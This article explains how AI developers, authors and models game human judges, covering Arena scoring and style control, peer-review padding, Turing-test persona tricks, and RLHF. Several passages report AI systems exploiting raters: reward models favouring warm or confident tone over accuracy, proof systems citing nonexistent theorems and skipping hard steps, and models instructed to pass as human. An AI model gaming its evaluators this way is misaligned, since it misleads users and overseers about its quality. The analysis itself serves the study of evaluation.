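# How Contestants Game Human Judges in AI Leaderboards, Competitions and Peer Review

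## What does it mean to game a human judge?

Some contests have no finishing line or answer key, so people decide who wins. Wine shows and essay prizes work this way, and so does much artificial intelligence (AI) research. Panels pick the winners of some AI competitions. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, and their votes produce a closely watched ranking. Researchers read one another's papers and recommend which ones a conference should accept. Developers also train AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

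A contestant is the model developer, author, competition entrant or model in training being judged. A judge is a person whose opinion decides the result. Contestants can raise their scores by improving their work or by influencing how it is judged. Gaming means effort that raises the score without raising quality. Quality is whatever the organisers want to reward, as a careful and fully informed judge would assess it.

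### A score in three parts

A judge's score $s$ splits into three terms:

$$s = q + m + e$$

Here $q$ is quality. The term $m$ is the impression, the part of the score that comes from something other than quality, such as a confident tone or a famous name, and that would recur if a similar judge scored the same work. The term $e$ is random error, from causes such as a tired reviewer or an unlucky choice of question, and it averages to zero.

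Impressions arise without anyone trying to create them. According to the 12 May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimated both effects and removed them from its scores. Neither effect involved gaming by a developer, which starts when a contestant puts effort into $m$.

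Adding judges reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If $n$ judges score independently, the typical random error in their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a million voters who all overrate long answers will overrate them as much as one such voter does.

With $q$ held fixed, a contestant can gain in only a few ways. One is to work on the impression itself, through polish, flattery or an air of authority. Another is to exploit the random error by submitting many entries and keeping the one that scores highest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two equally good entries will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above its true level, and the highest-scoring of ten will score 1.54 above. Private testing raises this concern because it lets a developer collect votes on unreleased versions before choosing one to publish, as Meta did with 27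 variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

The remaining way to game human judges is to exploit how they are chosen and how their scores are combined. If three reviewers would give a paper 5, 5 and 6, and the author gets one of the fives replaced by a friend who gives 10, the average rises from 5.3 to 7, while the median rises only from 5 to 6. Collusion rings, groups of authors who arrange to review and favour each other's papers, do this systematically.

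### Where gaming stops

An author who rewrites a muddled proof so that reviewers can follow it will probably get a better score. This is honest adaptation rather than gaming, because the clearer proof also improves the paper. A change is honest if a careful and fully informed judge would value it too.

The test is hard to apply to the formatting of chatbot answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, published a version of the ranking that controls for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items, to separate style from substance. But a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow or make a thin answer look thorough, and the vote doesn't show which happened. The correction removes the average effect of lists on votes, so a model that formats helpfully loses some credit it had earned. Nobody has a clean way to separate the two effects without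 checking how the list helped in each answer.

Gaming also differs from rule-breaking. An author who exceeds the page limit breaks a rule but may gain nothing by it, and plenty of gaming is within the rules. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows developers to test multiple variants of a model before making one public. Some of this testing is ordinary product development, because the winning variant may really be better.

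Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was a borderline case in April 2025. It beat well-known rivals on Arena, but the version that voters saw differed from the one Meta released to the public. Meta and Arena's operators interpreted the policy at the time differently. Arena then tightened its rules, and a developer who wants a score for a model before its release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The same conduct would distort the ranking equally under either wording, which is a good reason to define gaming by its effect on the score rather than by the rules. The rules also keep changing. As recently as 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included a sentence allowing the provider of a public model to choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The current policy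 no longer contains that sentence.

### Ten hours to divide

The usual name for the underlying problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In the three-part score, as long as contestants ignore $s$, impressions vary haphazardly and a high $s$ is a decent sign of a high $q$. Once a prize depends on $s$, contestants work to raise $m$, and a high $s$ increasingly identifies those who worked hardest at it.

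Goodhart's law gives the direction of the damage and leaves its size open. The size depends on what an hour spent on impression buys, compared with an hour of real work. Take a contestant with ten hours. An hour of polish adds two points to the score and nothing to quality. An hour of real work adds one point to both. If the contestant works for $w$ hours and polishes for the rest, then

$$\text{score} = w + 2(10 - w) = 20 - w, \qquad \text{quality} = w.$$

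An hour of real work earns the contestant one point less than an hour of polishing. Someone who cares only about the score polishes for all ten hours and finishes with a score of 20 and a quality of 0. A conscientious rival who does only real work finishes with a score of 10 and a quality of 10. The worse entry wins, even though the scores contain no random error.

Doubling the prize doesn't change this split, though it may tempt more people to polish. If the organisers can lower the return on polish from two points an hour to 0.9, the best plan becomes ten hours of real work. The change is this abrupt only because the returns in the example are constant. If the first hour of polish adds two points and each further hour adds half a point less than the one before, the contestant stops polishing after two hours, since a third would only break even with real work, and quality reaches 8. A conscientious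 contestant, who values a point of quality more than a point of score, will do real work even at the original rates.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the general version in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employer pays a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Strong pay for the measured task increases effort on it, and some of that effort is taken from the unmeasured one. If the tasks compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one matters enough, the employer does best to weaken the incentive, and in the extreme case to pay a flat wage. For example, paying schoolteachers according to pupils' test results takes time away from curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The flat wage works because people will do a certain amount of each task without extra pay.

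Contest organisers can follow only part of this advice. An employer can make pay more equal, but a contest has to rank its entrants. Organisers mostly have to measure quality better or reduce how much polish improves an entrant's rank.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models, labelled A and B, answer side by side. The visitor chooses A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), also described a filter that discards conversations naming a model or its maker. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had gathered 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models.

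Chiang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers rather than mark them because they saw little hope of getting so many strangers to apply one grading scale. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything a judge adds equally to both, such as general harshness, cancels out. Later evidence supports this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. An impression that only one answer makes does not cancel out, and contestants can cultivate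 that kind of impression.

To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a single score $R$ and ties the gap between two scores to the chance of a win:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

On 22 November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520. With a 7-point gap, the leader's expected win rate is $1/(1 + 10^{-7/400}) \approx 0.51$, so it should win about 51 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. A gap of 100 points would mean 64 wins in 100, and 400 points would mean 91.

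In practice, a computer starts from the recorded votes and searches for the set of scores that would have made them most probable. In the version described in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December 2023 blog post by the operators, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The post also announced that Arena would stop using its original Elo ratings, a chess system that gives recent games more weight. Chess players improve with time, but a fixed AI model does not, so the order of its games should not matter. To correct for a known influence on votes, such as an answer's left-hand position, Arena adds a term to the formula, estimates the size of the effect, and ranks the models with that effect removed.

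Random error also remains. In a November 2026 listing, Arena gave the top model a score of 1,526 points, with a margin of error of 10 points either way, based on 4,273 votes. A model in sixth place, with 84,375 votes, had a margin of only 3 points. Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each position, meaning the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow. The top two models both had a spread from first to third.

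When the gaps between models are small, a lucky score can raise a model's rank. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, noted that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. They compare an extra copy of a model to a lottery ticket, because each copy receives its own random draw of votes. If the 10-point margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and the best of ten identical entries would score nearly 8 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between first and second place. Arena partly addresses this for models that developers tested before release by marking their scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, since the fresh votes carry a new random error.

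### How a conference scores papers

At a large AI conference, authors submit papers without their names on them. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, look through the titles and abstracts and enter bids to show how much they want to review particular papers. Software then scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, typically using the bids and the similarity between the paper's text and the reviewer's own publications. An optimisation program picks the assignment with the highest total score that gives each paper enough reviewers, often three or four, keeps each reviewer's workload manageable, and avoids declared conflicts of interest such as recent co-authorship.

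Each reviewer writes a report and gives the paper an overall mark on a fixed scale. The authors reply, and the reviewers may discuss the paper and revise their marks. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs make the final decisions.

Averaging removes much less of the judges' individual error in peer review than on Arena. The average of three independent marks still has 58% of a single reviewer's typical error. Because the marks are absolute, a reviewer's harshness does not cancel out, and a good paper can be rejected because it drew three harsh reviewers. Who the judges are therefore matters far more than on Arena, and contestants, who also serve as reviewers, have some influence over this through their bids.

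### How RLHF uses ratings

In RLHF the contestant is the model itself. A developer has the model write two or more answers to each of many prompts and pays people to say which answer is better. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number $r$. The standard method is Bradley–Terry again, with individual answers in place of whole models:

$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

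The model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the first model from changing too much from its starting point.

The ten-hour problem arises in every update of this kind of training. If a warmer tone raises the reward more easily than a more accurate answer does, the model will become warmer, whether or not anything in it represents the raters or intends to please them. Gaming doesn't require a motive, because "effort" here means the pressure of the training algorithm.

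Chen and colleagues point out that an "acceptable" label meant something different in 2023 than in 2024, so a developer who pools labels from both years mixes different standards. On Arena, new votes can average out random errors, but a rater's mistake that gets into a reward model stays there, and the model in training can be rewarded for exploiting it thousands of times.

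## How have entrants won over the judges of AI competitions?

### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that by 2000 the average judge would identify the computer no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The first public contest to try the idea, the Loebner Prize, took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber, who served as a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

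The organisers knew that no program could pass the full test, so they made it easier. Each program's author chose a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper job advertisement. Each judge spent about seven minutes at each of eight terminals, six running programs and two connected to people. The judges then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

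Joseph Weintraub won the $1,500 prize with a program whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges judged it to be human. It used methods familiar from ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965. It looked for trigger words, produced stock remarks, and repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it replied that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does much about it, then asked why the judge needed to say so.

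A reply like that can pass for a joke in a whimsical conversation, but it reveals the program in a conversation about Burgundy wine, which was another entrant's topic. Shieber named the technique "parry's finesse" after Parry, an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell Parry's evasions from those of real patients. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and deserved to win.

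The judges' ideas about computers also helped entrants. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester suggest that frivolous answers fool lay people because they expect computers to be logical and literal-minded. The same expectation worked against Cynthia Clay, a human who was answering questions about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much. Deliberate typing errors also exploit this expectation, since they suggest a human typist and a program can produce them at will. Shieber listed random typing errors among the crude tricks that the contest rewarded.

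The ban on trickery then kept judges from using their best ways to detect a program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it. Shieber pointed out that this broke the rules, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke them.

Later entrants tried to steer the judge. Thomas Whalen, a Canadian researcher, won in 1994 with a program that answered questions about sex. The organisers dropped the topic restriction the next year, and Whalen gave his new program the character of Joe, a janitor worried about losing his job. He hoped the judges would ask about Joe's troubles and so keep to topics he had prepared for. The judges had no reason to do so, and Weintraub won again. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, later wrote an article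 called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes his view that the test "relies solely on the ability to fool people".

In Salon (1997), one of that year's judges recalled the sponsor, Hugh Loebner, saying that a lack of technical experience could even be a plus in a judge. Even so, the programs got little better at passing for people. In *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, de Aenlle (2001) reported that none succeeded at a contest in London. Loebner's terms required the organisers to award a prize every year, even if no program passed, so an entrant could win by seeming less mechanical than the others.

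That requirement was central to Shieber's critique. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and since nobody can invent the aerofoil in twelve months, everyone enters the next contest with bigger springs. In terms of the ten-hour example, an hour spent on jokes and typing errors raised an entrant's score at the next contest more than an hour of real research, which added almost nothing. Shieber contrasted this with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, whose founder set a definite half-mile course in 1959, when the task was just beyond existing technology. A team flew the course and won in 1977.

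Shieber proposed keeping human judgement but having a committee reward particular discoveries, from any field, for their originality and technical merit. Experts would then examine the work itself, whereas the Loebner judges could only report their impressions of a conversation.

### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, and 10 of the 30 judges took the program for a human after five-minute typed conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed, using a 30% threshold implied by Turing's prediction of how often computers would fool judges. Turing had not proposed the figure as a pass mark.

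Goostman's persona gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes, as whimsy had for Weintraub's program. A judge could attribute gaps in general knowledge to the boy's age, and clumsy or irrelevant sentences to his English. In 1991, one judge had already mistaken a program that talked like a seven-year-old for a person. Shieber asked who could fail to give a child of that age the benefit of the doubt.

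Goostman's 33% is also lower than the 50% that Weintraub's program achieved 23 years earlier. The percentage of judges fooled means little without the rules they judged under. The 1991 rules were much easier for programs, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots had got worse.

### Chatbots rated by their users

A contest can tell its judges that they are talking to a machine, so that it doesn't reward programs for posing as human. Amazon did this in the Alexa Prize, which it launched in 2016 for university teams. Owners of Alexa voice devices could chat with a team's program and then rate from one to five how they felt about speaking with it again. The long-term goal was a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation. The University of Washington's program won the first final in 2017 with an average rating of 3.17 and conversations of about ten minutes.

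These rules reward programs for being pleasant company, which is partly what the organisers wanted, but not for pretending to be human. However, users can enjoy a conversation for reasons unrelated to how well the program understood them. In ConvAI2, a research competition held in 2018, each program received a few sentences describing a character and had to get to know its partner. The team from the AI company Hugging Face led on the automatic measures, which compared a program's output with replies that people had written. But paid raters who held conversations with the finalists preferred a different entry, Lost in Conversation.

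Abigail See and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, used the ConvAI2 task to find out what affected such ratings. They took one model and adjusted four features of its replies: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the previous message, and how often it asked questions. Reducing repetition brought large gains, and asking more questions also made the chatbot more engaging. Raters found the best-tuned version about as engaging as the ConvAI2 winner, which had been trained on far more text, but still much less human than a person.

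Less repetition makes a conversation better by almost anyone's standard, so that gain is honest adaptation. Questions are harder to classify. A good listener asks them, but a program with nothing to say can also ask one at any time and leave the user to supply the content. A rating given at the end of the chat doesn't distinguish good listening from having nothing to say.

### Giving a model a persona

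Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, renewed researchers' interest in the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online version in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. With their best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA and only 66% for real people. Judges explained their decisions mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits.

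*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a later, stricter experiment. Each judge used a split screen to talk to a person and an AI model at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as the judge and the person being judged, and analysed 1,023 games. If judges cannot tell a model from a person, they should pick the model as the person in half of its games.

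GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied useful background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen that character after testing five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the model as the human.

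| Model | Judges | Plain instructions | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 | Online participants | 42% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 | Students | 26% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 | Online participants | 47% | 65% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which shows that the judges were not just guessing. The models still won most of their games when the test was repeated with 15-minute conversations, with GPT-5 winning 59% with the same persona and Llama 56%.

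Whether the persona counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to reward. If it is meant to measure intelligence, most of the gain seems to come from making a better impression, since the same model received both sets of instructions. Turing expected judges to ask about chess and mathematics, but only 12% of these games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a participant was the real person.

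If a test is meant to measure imitation, playing a believable character is the skill being tested. Jones and Bergen take roughly this view and call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They doubt that simple tricks can explain the result, because a model has to seem more human than a real person talking to the same judge. The models held up in that comparison when judges could ask anything, which is a good reason not to equate GPT-4.5 with Weintraub's program.

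Imitation doesn't explain the model's whole 73% win rate, because a perfect imitation of a person would win only 50% of the time. The other 23 points come from making a better impression on the judges, by fitting their picture of a person more closely than actual people do. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures fit with judges' expectations, and they suggest that the human participants might have done as well if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old. Some of the skill also belonged to the people who wrote the prompt. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take.

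Better questions might have changed the result. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful. But Weintraub's first suggestion for catching his program in 1991 was also to type gibberish, which the rules then forbade.

### Expert judges and wrong proofs

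Mathematics has a much firmer standard of quality than conversation, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. But a reader still has to decide whether it is valid, and a long, specialised argument may persuade them even if it is wrong. First Proof, a series of tests that a group of mathematicians began in February 2026, shows how experts cope with this problem. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research for the first round and briefly kept their solutions encrypted. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody formally graded the results.

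Some wrong proofs passed as right at first. Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense" and reported that experts were soon questioning several that had looked credible. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and initially believed that its answer to the second was probably correct. It withdrew that judgement in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, but still thought at least five other answers were likely to be right. For some problems, its staff had picked the best of a few attempts by eye. This favours the proof that looks most convincing, so it helps only as far as the person choosing can spot errors.

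The organisers changed almost everything for the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they ran four AI systems themselves and gave the 39 resulting solutions random animal names to hide which system had written each. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to referee the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees passed at least one solution as correct, apart from small repairs, for seven of the ten problems. One solution impressed them with a new approach to a problem about random processes.

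In their failed proofs, systems often worked through the routine parts in detail and then rushed past the hardest step, with only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. On a geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. Another of its errors involved the difference between a property holding everywhere and holding almost everywhere. The referees caught this too, but the organisers remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble finding it.

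Pages of correct routine work make a proof look careful, and a reader may not check a step that has a citation. Both raise a hurried judge's opinion of the proof without making it more valid.

The instructions to referees helped keep the quality of the writing from swaying their verdicts. Correctness counted most, and a correct, comprehensible solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. The referees passed proofs that they found clumsy and hard to follow. On a problem in matroid theory, they rejected a solution that they called generally lucid in style because it lacked the crucial step.

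Specialist judges also noticed copied ideas. Several solutions to one problem followed a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, but they did not credit it for the argument. One referee, whose identity the organisers said readers could guess, was shocked that a bibliography listed other papers but not his own. Uncredited borrowing can make a solution seem more original than it is, even when the mathematics is sound.

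In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers discouraged bluffing by introducing negative marks, so that a wrong answer scored worse than no answer (First Proof, 2026). Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and a blank earns nothing. A system with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by answering if wrong answers also earn nothing, but loses 0.4 if they lose a point. The referees also marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), so good writing can't make up for a gap in the proof.

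The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven when asked directly. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. Both systems did better on the mathematics than on presentation, the reverse of what one would expect if they had won the referees over with their presentation.

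### Taking the verdict away from the reader

Thirty specialists spent two days on the 39 solutions in First Proof's second round. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, too many for any panel to referee in the same way. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI Withdraws Three Preprints a Day After Releasing 722 Manuscripts*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for research at this level.

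A computer could check many of the results. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the Proof Is Checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, and Leech and colleagues counted complete certificates for 42%. Lean is a language for writing formal mathematics. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A system therefore can't get a proof accepted by calling a step standard or by citing a theorem that nobody has proved, the two habits First Proof's referees complained about most.

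Formal checking also makes selective publication less of a concern. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. When people judge the results, picking the best-looking tenth also picks out the errors that are hardest to see, but a formal proof that passes the checker is valid however many attempts failed before it.

People still have to decide whether the theorem in the code is the one that mathematicians wanted proved. In First Proof's second round, one system answered the geometry problem by proving a different and weaker theorem. A checker would accept a formal version of that proof, because every step could be correct. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that the formal statements still had to be compared with the originals. This takes much less work than refereeing a proof, since the reader can ignore the argument and study only the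 definitions and the final claim. Lean also can't judge whether a result is interesting or whether its author has credited the right people, so a contest that rewards those qualities still needs human judges.

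## What wins raters' votes besides a better answer?

First Proof's referees could check a proof line by line. Most people who rate chatbot answers have less time and expertise, so they judge partly by how an answer looks and sounds. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because good answers also tend to be longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones. The best experiments change one feature, keep the content the same, and randomly assign which version each rater sees.

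### Padding

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran an experiment on review length at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They wrote longer versions of ten reviews of ten papers without adding anything new. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the text of multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee a batch of papers) each rated either the short or the long version of one review, for a paper they had not handled.

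Goldberg and colleagues found that padding reviews with nearly 500 useless words raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. If one rater of each version is chosen at random and ties are split evenly, the padded review scores higher 64% of the time. Their estimate of how much reviews at the conference differed in underlying quality implies a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised a middling review's score by as much as a real improvement that would lift it above about three-quarters of the others.

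The raters also scored each review on particular qualities. Padding most improved the score for coverage (whether the review dealt with everything it should), which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Both versions covered exactly the same material, so the raters were wrong to think the padded one covered more. Meta-reviewers gave padding a smaller bonus than ordinary reviewers did, 0.39 points against 0.58, but only 124 of them took part, so the difference could easily be chance. All the raters knew they were in a study, and they might have read more carefully if someone's award had depended on the score.

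A hurried reader who trusts the longer referee report may often be right, at least until reviewers learn that length earns them credit. *On the peer review reports* (2023) examined about 85,000 publications and found that those with longer referee reports tended to be cited more. *WarrantScore* (2026) used padded near-copies of 1,000 reviews to test whether automatic measures of review quality give both versions the same score, as they should.

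### Confident wording

To study tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. Telling a model to sound confident may also change what it asserts, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

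| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking of the three styles by number of errors was the reverse of the correct one. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The cautious answers had the fewest, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

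The researchers' percentages are rough because each rests on at most 60 answers (300 divided among five styles) and because the researchers were checking their own hypothesis. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The crowdworkers' shortfall, about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, is much less likely to be due to chance.

Difficult vocabulary didn't have the same effect. Hosking and colleagues also asked for simple and for complex language, and the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed. Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), but the influence could run in either direction, since people may hear confidence in an answer they already like. Another test in the study suggests that raters' general opinion of an answer affects how they judge its details. When crowdworkers saw an answer to a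 different question from the one shown, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate.

Raters may also care less about factual errors than about more visible faults. In the same study, a refusal lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

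A stricter design would hold length fixed as well as content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) came close. It used software to rewrite an answer in two versions of about the same length, one specific and one that touched on many aspects of the topic without giving detail on any. Since both were machine rewrites, they differed mainly in vagueness. But the study tested preference models, the programs that predict which answer people will choose, and a program can have weaknesses that people don't share.

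### Praise

Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. In 418 pairs of reviews, the same author had rated one that recommended accepting a paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, two and a half times the effect of padding.

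These results don't isolate the effect of flattery, because the recommendations weren't randomly assigned and an author may sincerely think that a reviewer who rejected the paper misunderstood it. Still, the other raters showed no strong preference for favourable reviews, so the effect seems to come from having a stake in the paper. Many chatbot users are in the same position as the authors, such as those who ask for an opinion on their own business plan and then vote on the reply.

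### How style control works

Arena has far more votes than any of these experiments has ratings, but its voters never see the same content in two styles. Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, therefore works statistically. As LMSYS explained in *Does style matter?* (2024), it adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only added term, the formula is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

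Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is the advantage length gives. One unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 Arena points. If $\gamma$ is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

To get $z$, LMSYS divides the difference in length between the two answers by their total length, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 20-token gap comes to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the results so that one unit of $z$ can be read as one standard deviation and the effects of different features can be compared. It treats the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases in the same way, each with its own $\gamma$. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the style coefficients along with the models' strengths.

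The coefficient for length was 0.249. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one unit longer should therefore win $1/(1 + e^{-0.249})$, or 56%, of the votes, an advantage of about 43 Arena points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, equivalent to 3 to 5 points each.

Suppose a model called Wordy wins 55 of every 100 votes against a model called Terse, and its answers are always longer by one unit. The calculation goes as follows:

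1. Wordy's odds of winning are 55 to 45, and the natural logarithm of 55/45 is 0.20.
2. Length accounts for 0.25 of this, which leaves −0.05 for the difference in strength.
3. A difference of −0.05 corresponds to a win rate of 49%, so Wordy would narrowly lose if the two models wrote equally long answers.

Wordy goes from about 35 points ahead to about 8 behind. The 0.25 comes from other comparisons on the site, where a model's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If models tend to do better against the same opponents when their answers are longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. Wordy's votes alone could not have produced this estimate, because its answers were always longer by the same amount, so its wins might have come from length or from content.

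When LMSYS applied the correction in August 2024, ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but several models below it moved a long way, including some that had previously shared a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length removed | Markup removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
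| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini were small, cheap models. Many users had wondered how GPT-4o mini could rank above Claude models that seemed better in everyday use. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh.

The features overlap, so one feature's coefficient can include the effect of another. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, but fell to 0.031 when it included length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from answers with lists being longer.

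### Llama 4 Maverick

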